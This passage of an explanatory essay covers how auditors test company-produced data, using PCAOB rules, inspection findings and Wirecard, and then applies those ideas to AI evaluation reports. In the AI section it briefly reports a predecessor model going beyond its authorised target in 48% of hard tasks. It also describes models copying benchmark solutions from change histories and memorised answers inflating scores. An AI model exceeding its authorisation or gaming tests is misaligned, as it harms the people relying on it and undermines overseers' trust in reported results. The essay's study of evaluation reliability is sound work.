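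The formula assumes that the auditor chooses the items at random from a population much larger than the sample. An auditor may instead choose the largest debts or the ones that look suspicious. This is often sensible, because a few large debts can make up most of the total. But under the PCAOB's rules this is not sampling, and the auditor cannot project the results to the other debts. The formula also counts errors and ignores their size, so a 5% error rate could affect much more than 5% of the money.

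The bound covers only the population from which the auditor drew the sample. The pump company has 5,000 unpaid invoices, but the report lists only 4,800. The subsidiary's 200 missing invoices could not have been sampled, so the calculation gives no information about them. The same would be true of test runs missing from an AI developer's run log.

Sampling also limits what tracing can find. Suppose the subsidiary made 4% of the group's September shipments. A random sample of 25 September shipments would miss the subsidiary about 36% of the time, and a sample of 59 would miss it about 9% of the time. But the auditor has no particular reason to choose September. If the group ships about the same amount every month, the subsidiary's September shipments are only about 0.33% of the year's total, and a sample of 59 from the whole year would miss them about 82% of the time.

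The auditor can do better by taking a separate sample from each subsidiary, because any shipment from the one with the broken link would reveal the problem. The PCAOB also allows the auditor to examine 100% of a population, for example when a computer can do the work effectively. If the transport company sends its full list of deliveries electronically, the auditor can match every delivery with the ledger. That removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but the list itself could still be incomplete.

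### Testing the controls instead

Direct tests take time, and a large company may have dozens of important reports. The auditor can instead test the controls that should keep those reports accurate and complete.

General IT controls apply to a whole system and cover access, changes to programs, and routine operations such as the overnight transfer of invoices to the ledger. BDO has the auditor ask who can run a report and who can change the data or logic behind it, since the second group should be much smaller. The auditor also checks whether somebody authorised, tested and approved each program change, and whether staff notice and correct failed transfers. A good control over transfers would have caught the pump company's broken link in September.

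Automated application controls work inside a particular program. In SAICA's example, the car-parts maker's system checks whether a customer has enough credit before approving an order. To test this, an auditor could enter one order just above a customer's credit limit and one just below it in a test copy of the system, and see whether it blocks only the first. Since a program normally treats the same input in the same way every time, the auditor needs far fewer tests than for a clerk, whose care may vary from day to day.

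To test the controls over changes, the auditor obtains a list of the year's changes to the ageing query and inspects the approval for each. SAICA gives lists of system changes and of administrators as examples of company-produced information, so the auditor has to test these lists too. For example, if the list shows no changes but the system shows that the query was last modified in August, the list is incomplete.

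The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly. They cannot conclude that it is effective just because they found no misstatements. The ageing report may be right this year even though 40 employees could have altered the query.

### Relying on an earlier test

If the auditor tested the ageing query last year and nobody has changed it since, it should still work. AS 2201 therefore allows the auditor, under certain conditions, to conclude that an automated control remains effective without repeating the previous year's specific tests. Auditors call this benchmarking, and they call the original test the baseline.

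The standard sets no fixed period for retesting. Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, considers three years generally appropriate, or sooner if the system's configuration changes significantly. It also warns that the method is typically unsuitable for high-risk areas such as revenue. Even for a suitable report, the auditor has to check the settings and any later edits each time, because these can change while the query stays the same.

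The saving depends mainly on how many reports the system produces. Suppose a direct test of one report takes 10 hours, and testing the general IT controls takes 80 hours a year. Under the controls route, each report also needs a 4-hour baseline test in the first year and an hour's check in each later year. The hours over three years are:

| Number of reports | Direct tests | Controls route |
|---|---|---|
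| 5 | 150 | 270 |
| 30 | 900 | 420 |

These figures are invented, but they show why testing controls suits a large company with many standard reports and is often wasted effort at a small one. If the auditor must test the general IT controls anyway for an opinion on internal control, relying on them for reports takes even less extra work.

Under PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 5*, an earlier version of AS 2201, good evidence about the controls ordinarily lets the auditor do less testing elsewhere, but not drop it entirely. SAICA points out that the international standards require some direct testing of every material account, however good the controls are. Direct tests alone are sometimes not enough. If a company takes orders, delivers a service and collects payment entirely by computer, there may be no document outside the system to check a transaction against, in which case the auditor has to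 test the controls.

A company's internal auditors may already have tested these controls, and the external auditor may use their work. The PCAOB says the external auditor should consider how competent and objective the internal auditors are. For example, internal auditors are less objective if they report to the manager in charge of the control. The external auditor should also test some of their work, and do more of the testing personally where the risk is higher.

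### When the controls route fails

The controls may not cover the report. A company might have strict rules for changing its standard ageing report, while an analyst uses a custom query that nobody else has checked. Relying on tests of the standard report's controls is then a mistake, one of those described in Practice Alert 11, because those tests don't cover the query. The same problem arises when an employee exports a spreadsheet from a well-controlled system and then edits it.

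A weakness in a general control can also affect many reports at once. If former employees can still log in and change data, the auditor cannot rely on the system for the ageing report, the inventory report or the sales report. With direct tests, an error in one report does not necessarily undermine the others. An auditor who finds a weakness in a general control has to consider every other control that depends on that one, and may have to return to direct tests late in the audit, when little time is left.

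The most serious limit is that the people in charge of the controls can get around them. The PCAOB acknowledges in AS 2201 that this can happen through collusion or improper management override. Suppose the chief financial officer wants to report smaller losses and tells an administrator to change the dates of 50 old invoices. The query is unchanged, the administrator has permission to edit the data, and the officer who should review the change is the one who asked for it. All of the tests in the previous section could still pass. The auditor would be more likely to find the false dates by comparing some of the invoices with the customers' copies.

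The PCAOB says that companies can build in safeguards that reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. For example, a company might keep a record of data changes that the finance department cannot alter, and have someone outside that department review it. This would help if the chief financial officer colluded with one administrator, but less if the reviewer were also involved. At Equity Funding, managers and employees worked together to produce false records, so testing whether employees followed management's instructions would have been little use. Where managers have a strong reason to misstate a figure, it makes sense to test the figure directly with evidence from outside the company, even if testing controls is cheaper.

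### Work by the company's own specialists

Some figures depend on knowledge that accountants and auditors don't have. A company may need a geologist to estimate its oil reserves, or an engineer to estimate the cost of cleaning up polluted land. Appendix A of AS 1105 covers this work when the company employs or hires the specialist. It excludes specialists in income taxes and information technology.

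Suppose the pump company has to clean up an old factory site. Its engineer estimates that the company must remove 40,000 tonnes of soil at $150 a tonne, or $6.0 million in total. The PCAOB requires the auditor to look at the engineer's qualifications, experience and reputation, and at whether the company could significantly influence the engineer's judgement. An employee whose bonus depends on the company's profit is easier to influence than an outside engineer with many clients, although even the outside engineer may want to keep the company's business.

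The engineer's reputation does not settle whether the estimate is right. The auditor also has to evaluate what went into it:

- **Data.** The 40,000 tonnes come from the company's survey of the site, so the auditor should test whether the survey is accurate and complete. If it omits a plot with 10,000 tonnes of polluted soil, the estimate is $1.5 million too low, however skilled the engineer is. If the engineer also uses data from outside the company, the auditor should evaluate whether they are relevant and reliable.
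- **Assumptions.** The auditor should evaluate whether $150 a tonne is reasonable, for instance by comparing it with recent contracts for similar work. If management supplied the figure, the auditor follows the PCAOB's rules for testing management's own estimates.
- **Methods.** The auditor should evaluate whether the method is appropriate under the accounting rules, and whether the engineer applied the data and assumptions properly. For example, the calculation might leave out the cost of disposing of the soil.

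The amount of evidence the auditor needs depends on how important the estimate is, how likely a material misstatement is, how able the specialist is and how much influence the company has over the specialist. For example, the auditor needs more evidence for a $6.0 million estimate by an employee than for a minor estimate by an independent expert. The international rule is less specific. Paragraph 8 of ISA 500, in IAASA's edition, requires the auditor to evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, understand the expert's work, and evaluate whether it is suitable evidence. The auditor must do this only as far as necessary, given how significant the work is to the audit.

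IAASA also separates work that a company commissions from information that an outside body publishes for general use. An actuarial firm may publish life expectancy tables that many pension funds use, and these are ordinarily external information. If a company pays the same firm to estimate its pension debts, the estimate is the work of management's expert. A firm can have both roles, but not for the same piece of information.

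After these checks, the auditor evaluates whether the specialist's findings support the figure in the accounts. The PCAOB lists any restrictions or disclaimers in the specialist's report as factors to consider. If the engineer writes that the estimate relies on the company's survey, which nobody has checked independently, the auditor cannot treat the engineer's signature as evidence that the survey is complete. The auditor would have to test the survey, perhaps by comparing its plots with old maps of the factory and taking soil samples from land it left out.

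## 2014 to 2026: what inspectors found, and documents that pass through the company

Years after Practice Alert 11, PCAOB inspectors were still finding lists and reports that auditors had not tested, and the board's staff published a review of the problem in April 2024. Evidence from outsiders, such as bank statements and customers' orders, raises a related problem because it often reaches the auditor through the company. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after reporting bank balances that did not exist. The PCAOB has since adopted a rule on outside documents that a company passes to its auditor.

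### What the 17% figure measures

PCAOB inspectors examine parts of selected audits, reading the auditors' working papers and interviewing the people who did the work. If they still believe a deficiency exists after discussing it with the firm, they describe it in a written notice called a comment form. The form is preliminary because, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), the firm can respond in writing before the staff decide whether the matter belongs in the inspection report.

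The PCAOB staff reported in their April 2024 review that about 17% of the comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles concerned insufficient testing of company-produced information or other data. The PCAOB (2024) instead gave the figure as about 17% of the audits inspected in its press release on the review.

These could be very different numbers. Suppose inspectors look at 200 audits and issue 100 comment forms. If 17% of the forms concern data, they come from at most 17 audits, or 8.5% of the total. If 17% of the audits have the problem, that is 34 audits. The staff review is more detailed and explains what a comment form is, so its version is probably correct.

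Neither version gives the rate for audits in general. Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they seem risky, which probably raises the rate. On the other hand, the PCAOB cautions that its inspections are not designed to find every deficiency in the audits they cover.

### What auditors left untested

As in the invoice example, some auditors had drawn samples from a company's list without doing enough to test whether the list was complete, even for accounts with a significant risk of misstatement.

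Other auditors relied on a specialist's estimate without testing the company data behind it. The PCAOB staff mention estimates of oil and gas reserves and pension debts. To estimate what a company owes its pensioners, an actuary needs a list of the plan's members, with details like their ages and years of service. If the list leaves out 200 retired members, each with a pension worth about $150,000, the estimate will be about $30 million too low. The auditor could find the missing members by checking the names in the pension payment records against the list.

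Auditors also accepted figures from outside the company without considering whether they were relevant and reliable. The staff's examples include the risk-free interest rates and equity-risk premiums that companies use to check whether long-lived assets have lost value. An equity-risk premium is the extra return that investors expect for holding shares instead of safe bonds. Small differences in these rates can change the result of the check. A factory that earns $10 million a year indefinitely is worth $125 million at a discount rate of 8% and $100 million at 10%. If the accounts show it at $120 million, that figure looks too high only at 10%.

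Inspectors repeatedly found auditors comparing revenue with an expected figure without assessing the system reports they had used to calculate it. They found similar gaps in correlation analysis, in which auditors use software to measure how closely figures such as sales, customers' debts and cash receipts rise and fall together. McKesson's false trade might well have passed such a test.

### Data from service organisations

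Many companies pay an outside firm, called a service organisation, to process their payroll, sales or pension records. A service organisation usually has too many clients for every client's auditor to test its systems, so it hires its own auditor to report on its controls. The clients' auditors can use that report.

The report may assume that the client operates some controls of its own. For example, a payroll firm may calculate pay correctly from the list of employees it receives, but it will go on paying people who have left unless the client removes them from the list. In one case, a company used a service organisation to process and record its revenue, and the company's auditor relied on controls over the transaction data. The service organisation's auditor had specified controls that the company needed to have in place, but PCAOB staff found that the company's auditor had not tested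 whether they worked.

In another case, the auditor used data from the firm that kept a company's pension plan records without checking whether the data were accurate and complete. The staff suggest that auditors check whether a service organisation's report covers the controls over the data they want to use, what the report excludes, and how much time has passed since the period it covers. If the report does not cover accuracy and completeness, the auditor has to test them another way.

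The staff also describe good practices at some firms. One is to keep a central record of every report used in an audit, with the system it came from, how the auditors tested it and what they concluded. Another is for the auditors to work with their computer specialists to map how data move between the company's systems. This could reveal where data might be lost, as the pump subsidiary's invoices were.

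### Inspections in 2024

Overall inspection results improved in 2024, when the PCAOB inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits of public companies. The PCAOB staff calculated how many of these audits had, or were expected to have, a deficiency so significant that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion:

| Firms | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% |
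| Big Four firms in the United States | 26% | 20% |
| Firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 53% | 52% |
| Firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 67% | 61% |

Some of the 2024 figures are estimates because the staff had not finished every inspection report. They attribute the improvement to more in-person work, better training, more people in the firms' national offices and closer supervision.

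An audit with such a deficiency may still have reached the right opinion. The rates cover every kind of serious deficiency, so the testing of company-produced information may have improved more or less than the overall rates did.

### Wirecard

Munich-based Wirecard was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. It became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that half of its revenue and €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist (The Irish Times, *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work*, 2023). The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for nearly a decade before refusing to approve the 2019 accounts in the summer of 2020.

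Wirecard claimed to hold large amounts of cash at a bank in Singapore. According to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024), EY failed for several years to request crucial account information from that bank. A review for the German parliament concluded in 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud risk and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on several key questions, although inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence.

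Cash at a bank should be one of the easier assets to check. The auditor finds the bank's address independently, asks what accounts the company has and how much was in them at the year end, and has the bank reply directly. A bank statement forwarded by the company is weaker evidence, because the company could have changed the balance or invented the whole document. A letter from a person or firm the company appointed to look after the money has a similar weakness if the company can influence them.

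If EY had written to the Singapore bank, an honest reply would have shown whether the money was there. Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in the criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, said in court that EY could have handled the matter differently and that the affair would then have come to light more than a year earlier. EY has said it deeply regrets not finding the fraud sooner.

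Wirecard had hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate allegations in the *Financial Times*. In April 2020, shortly before the collapse, KPMG reported that it could not confirm at least €1 billion of cash. This account comes from UBC Wiki, a student course site, and is weaker evidence than the regulator's findings.

The German audit regulator, APAS (2023), decided on March 31, 2023 that the audits of Wirecard and its banking subsidiary for 2016 to 2018 had breached professional duties. It took action against EY and five auditors. Cases against seven others ended because they had given up their licences. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reports that EY was fined €500,000 and banned for two years from new audits of public-interest companies, although it could renew existing contracts. EY dropped its appeal in March 2024, saying it did not agree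 with all of the findings, and the ban ended in March 2026.

Press accounts differ on how serious the regulator thought the failures were. In 2023 *The Irish Times* reported that APAS had not formally decided whether EY had acted negligently or with intent. A year later, people with direct knowledge of the investigation told the *Financial Times* that APAS considered the audits at least negligent and in some cases grossly negligent, but had not established criminal intent. German law would cap EY's liability in a civil case at €4 million if there was no criminal intent.

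According to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026), Germany's highest civil court has confirmed that investors cannot bring claims against EY in a group case about Wirecard's false accounts for 2014 to 2018, because Wirecard's management published the accounts. Investors can still sue EY separately for failing in its duties as auditor. The criminal trial was close to a verdict. Everyone involved accepted that there had been fraud on a scale of billions, but they disagreed about who had committed it.

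### A rule for outside documents that the company passes on

The PCAOB approved a new standard on written confirmations, AS 2310, in September 2023. It applies to audits of financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. But an auditor who needs to check thousands of orders or payments can't easily write to every customer, so they often use the copies of these records in the company's systems.

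The 2010 rule on company-produced information did not specifically cover these copies. In PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), the board explains that a company can modify such information while it has it, and adds paragraph .10A to AS 1105 to address this risk. Under the new paragraph, the auditor should:

- find out where the information came from, how the company received, stored and processed it, and what changes the company made before passing it on
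- test whether the company modified the information and what effect this had, or test the controls over how the company received, stored and processed it.

Suppose a customer emails an order for 100 pumps and the company enters it in its system. The auditor can compare the entry with the email or get the order directly from the customer. The order is still reliable if the company has changed only the date from the European to the American format, but not if the quantity in the entry is now 1,000.

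Comparing the entry with the company's copy of the email will reveal a quantity changed in the system, but may not reveal a forged email. Getting the order from the customer would expose the forgery if the customer is real, which McKesson's supposed suppliers were not. The auditor also has to understand the source, because showing only that a document has not changed since it arrived is little help if the company arranged for it to arrive.

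Several commenters objected to the draft rule. Many thought it would make auditors test the company's controls, and one pointed out that some smaller companies have no controls an auditor could test. The PCAOB replied that it had not intended to require tests of controls, and rewrote the paragraph so that auditors can test the information itself.

Another commenter asked when outside information becomes company-produced information. For example, a company may receive a customer's order, copy it into another system, combine it with other orders and calculate a total. The PCAOB did not specify exactly when the change occurs. It asked auditors to follow the information from the company's receipt of it to their own, and to pay attention to any changes along the way. This is reasonable, since the risk depends on what the company has done to the order. But auditors may still disagree about whether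 a heavily processed report falls under the old paragraph or the new one.

An investor group wanted the rule to also cover digital information kept outside the company. The PCAOB considered its existing requirements clear enough for information that auditors obtain directly from outside sources.

The amendments apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2025. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the first audit under paragraph .10A is the audit of 2026, which the auditor will normally finish in early 2027. Inspection results that show whether the rule works will come after that.

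### An example with bank data

PCAOB's staff guidance *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (October 2025) shows how an auditor might apply the rule. In one example, the auditor wants to know whether a company's recorded sales took place. The risk of misstatement is moderate, and the auditor has identified no fraud risks. Every day, the company's bank sends it data on customers' payments, which the company's accounting system converts into another format and stores. The company gives these data to the auditor, who uses software to compare them with every sale that customers have paid for.

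This comparison covers every paid sale, but it does not test whether the payment data have changed since the bank sent them. If the company recorded a sale of $8,000, the customer paid $5,000, and an employee changed the payment in the system to $8,000, the auditor's software would find that the sale and payment matched exactly.

The auditor therefore also has to either compare some of the payments with the bank statements, which would show the $5,000, or test the controls over how the system receives, converts and stores the data. In the staff's example, the comparison is enough if it finds no differences, and testing the controls is enough if they are effective.

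A selection could still miss a few altered payments. The auditor could compare every payment if the bank statements were in a suitable electronic form.

The auditor also gets the bank statements from the company, which receives them through the bank's online portal. They are useful here only because the auditor has already tested their reliability while auditing the company's cash. If a company forged both the payment data and the statements, the two would match, as McKesson's records did. In an audit with a known fraud risk, getting the statements directly from the bank would be safer.

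### When the auditor need not test for changes

When the SEC approved the amendments in August 2024, it encouraged the PCAOB to give guidance on paragraph .10A. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (September 2025) limited how the board would enforce the rule. If an auditor concludes that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable, the PCAOB will not treat the lack of a separate test for changes as a breach of its standards. The auditor must base this conclusion on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information to the audit and the results of other audit work, such as finding out how the company handles the information.

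The October guidance applies this to suppliers' invoices. In its example, a company has many small expenses with many suppliers, none of them related to the company. The suppliers send their invoices as PDF files, and the company stores them unchanged. Because the risk is low and no single invoice matters much, the auditor can use the invoices without separately testing whether they were changed.

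This seems a sensible way to save work, but it depends on the auditor being right about how the company stores its invoices. If the auditor knows this only because the accounts department said so, the conclusion is based on inquiry alone. Small items aren't always safe either, because many small false ones can add up, as they did at Equity Funding. The auditor should therefore judge the risk for all the expenses together, as well as the importance of each invoice.

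### Is the testing worth its cost?

Companies as well as auditors have to do this work, because management must make sure that the reports it uses in its own controls are right. According to KPMG's *IPE audits and inspections*, inspectors have recently called for more evidence that companies test their reports and document the results. KPMG surveyed clients with market values from $200 million to more than $300 billion, asking how many reports they had to test, who was responsible and what difficulties they had. KPMG is well placed to know about these difficulties, but it also sells help to companies whose processes need constant rework each year.

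The case against extensive testing is that most reports are probably right, so most tests find nothing. As a made-up example, suppose testing a report takes 10 hours and 1 in 200 reports contains a material error. Even if the tests catch every error, auditors spend 2,000 hours for each one they find, so an auditor might object to testing every report equally. Those hours could be a poor use of time if the error is $100,000, but a very good one if it is €1.9 billion of missing cash.

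The PCAOB answers that auditors should adjust the work to the risk. Paragraph .10A does not specify which tests to do, when to do them or how many to do, and a test that the auditor is already doing may be enough. In an example from the PCAOB's staff, an auditor recalculating a company's income tax compares the tax rates in the company's file with those on the tax authorities' websites. This comparison also tests whether the file is reliable, so the auditor need not do another test.

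This is a better answer to the complaint about needless work than to the one about difficult cases. An auditor can easily look up a tax rate but may have no independent source for a company's sales data. The 17% figure does not settle the argument either, because it counts insufficient tests, not the misstatements that better tests would have found. A fair estimate of the benefit should also include errors that companies correct, and frauds that managers do not attempt, because they expect an auditor to check.

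### The international and private-company standards

In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the standards for audits of private companies. Its standard on audit evidence is SAS 142, listed in its rulebook as AU-C 500. The institute has published examples of how auditors can use one procedure for two purposes, and some commenters asked the PCAOB to add a similar example to AS 1105. The PCAOB decided not to, because auditors' use of technology keeps changing. Its draft did refer to an example, in which an auditor analyses a company's purchases to see how much it pays new suppliers, which may reveal a new risk, and also matches every order with an invoice and a payment. Under the amended rule, a procedure counts for both purposes only if the auditor achieves both.

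The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, has been working on a new ISA 500 since 2019. Its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2022) would limit the definition of audit evidence to information to which the auditor has applied audit procedures. A list of unpaid invoices would be "information intended to be used as audit evidence" until the auditor had evaluated it.

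The 2022 draft also required auditors to evaluate the relevance and reliability of all such information, whether it came from inside or outside the company. Under this single requirement, auditors do not have to decide whether a customer order still counts as outside information after the company has processed it. However, the requirement is less specific than paragraph .10A, which directs auditors to look for changes the company has made.

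The IAASB did not finalise that draft. Commenters raised many questions about technology, and according to the IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2025), the board took these up in a wider project on audit evidence and how auditors respond to risk. On August 5, 2026, the IAASB (2026) published new drafts of ISA 500, ISA 330 (responses to risk) and ISA 520 (analytical procedures). The board proposes another new definition of audit evidence, stronger requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability, and more emphasis on the purpose of each audit procedure. It decided against separate rules for particular technologies because such rules might soon be out of date.

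The consultation is open until December 15, 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for the final standards. The board is also revising its standards on inventory and written confirmations, the two checks that American accountants made standard after McKesson & Robbins. IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) lists February 2027 as the start of public consultation on those drafts if the board approves them in December. For now, auditors who follow the international standards work under the existing ISA 500.

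## Evaluation reports on AI models: where errors and omissions enter

AI developers test their own models and publish the results, much as companies publish their own accounts. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document describing a new model and its performance. Developers later published system cards, which are longer and cover safety tests and safeguards, and risk reports, which use test results and other evidence to argue how dangerous a model is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for dangerous capabilities as a key part of developers' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House, and a European Union code of practice.

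OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card and a post of test results. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on a cybersecurity test. It also said that Astra never went beyond its authorised target when it faced a difficult or impossible task, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. Readers of such a post usually see the final figures but not the test runs behind them.

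### From test run to published claim

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's computer network. Its staff build 20 simulated networks, have the model attack each one 100 times, and report that the model succeeded in 2.5% of attempts. Errors and omissions can enter at every step between the first attack and the reported result. The table applies the auditors' terms, accuracy and completeness, to these steps by analogy.

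| Step | Accuracy failure | Completeness failure | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer tests one version and releases another | The report omits results for other versions | Identifiers of all saved versions |
| Prompts and tools | The settings differ from those in the report | The report omits results under stronger settings | The settings file saved with each run |
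| Runs | The log shows actions the model did not take | Some runs never reach the log | Billing and access records |
| Scoring | The scoring program rejects a successful attack | Some runs receive no score | The model's full output and the scorer's decision |
| Exclusions | The stated reason for removing a run is false | Staff remove valid runs | The full log, with a reason for each removal |
| Aggregation | Staff calculate the rate wrongly | The average omits some networks | The calculation and the results for each network |
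| Wording | The conclusion goes beyond the figures | The sentence omits important conditions | Drafts and earlier published versions |

A good run log would contain most of these records. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into what the model receives, does and produces. The log should therefore include the instructions and tools, every action and its result, the final answer, and the scorer's rules and decision. A reviewer who receives only a list of passes and failures can check the arithmetic but not the steps that led to each result.

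### Versions tested but not published

Before a release, a developer often has several candidate versions of a model. It can test all of them and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a question, compares answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The website turns these votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that scores d points more than another should win this share of the votes between them:

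1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 17 points therefore means winning about 52% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 of these contests from the website between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main ranking in the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate ranking for vision. Like an auditor who traces payments to invoices, they started from a record in which the unpublished versions would appear, so they did not depend on a list from Meta.

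To measure the benefit of choosing the best score, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the developer where several of them worked. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. The difference was due to chance, but a developer that published only the higher score would get credit for it.

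The benefit of luck grows with the number of attempts. A margin of 20 or so points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. If a developer entered 27 identical models and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average. Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing the best one also brings a genuine improvement. In a second experiment, two different versions of a Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

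Arena, which runs the website, replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It said that the scores of the identical copies were statistically compatible. It also objected to Singh and colleagues' simulation of the gain from private testing, because they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues report the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

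Arena has the better argument about the size of the effect, at least for models that stay on the website long. But its policy was to publish results only for publicly available models, so a reader could not tell whether a score was a developer's only attempt or the best of 27. Omitting the other results matters more in a developer's own report, because a lucky score in a system card stays there unless somebody repeats the test, whereas new votes gradually correct one on Chatbot Arena. For a dangerous capability, a developer would benefit from publishing the lowest score instead of the highest.

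The published score may also come from a different model than the one the public can use. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing results from an internal version of Llama 4. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" them.

### Two scores for one model on one day

A score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls its tools, instructions and memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out. The foundation that runs it, ARC Prize, tested Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the day of the launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model thinks before it acts:

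| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

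OpenAI had already argued for these features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, and eventually its oldest moves too, so the model had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI considered its settings fairer because ChatGPT and its coding product use them. ARC Prize wanted a common interface for comparing developers, and thought that a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games with it.

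Both of Astra's headline scores are accurate, but neither is precise enough without the name of its harness. The standard score is better for comparing models, and the other for judging what customers can do with Astra. In a test of a dangerous capability, the higher score would usually matter more, because an attacker could use the same features.

OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Astra had reached 99.9%, but did not name the harness in that sentence. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admitted making the same mistake in its own coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. ARC Prize now labels each result with its harness.

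The format of the questions can change an evaluation's conclusion. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined a virology test in OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI asked for one correct answer to each question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at the task.

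An agent's instructions can also give away answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a public ranking of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), reports that one agent from a benchmark's official software had real test questions among the worked examples in its instructions. The ranking's operators noticed this only when they analysed the logs after testing, and they removed the agent's results.

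### When the scoring is wrong

A reviewer can find that a published score matches the run log even though the scoring was wrong. OpenAI found many such errors in 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used tests of programming ability. Both tests give a model real software problems and count a problem as solved only if the model's code passes every hidden check.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems. These were problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws:

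- In 35.5%, the checks demanded specific details that a correct solution did not need. One problem required a function with a particular name that did not appear in the instructions.
- In 18.8%, the checks tested features that the instructions did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

That makes about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. Some of the remaining failures may therefore have been caused by flaws in the test.

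Other errors raised the scores. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory, which suggests that the models had seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. Nobody could tell from the total score how good the models were, because the flawed checks lowered it and the memorised solutions raised it.

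OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, found that 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken (27.4%). Software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the overall share at about 30%. The engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they could not have found flaws in the other 445.

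The best models had scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some checks were so weak that they accepted incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

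Reperformance would not necessarily have exposed these problems. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 to validate CAIS's own setup. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported the results correctly, but repeating a test with the same faulty checks reproduces the faulty scores. To find the flaws, a reviewer has to read the instructions, the checks and some of the model's solutions, much as an auditor evaluates a specialist's method.

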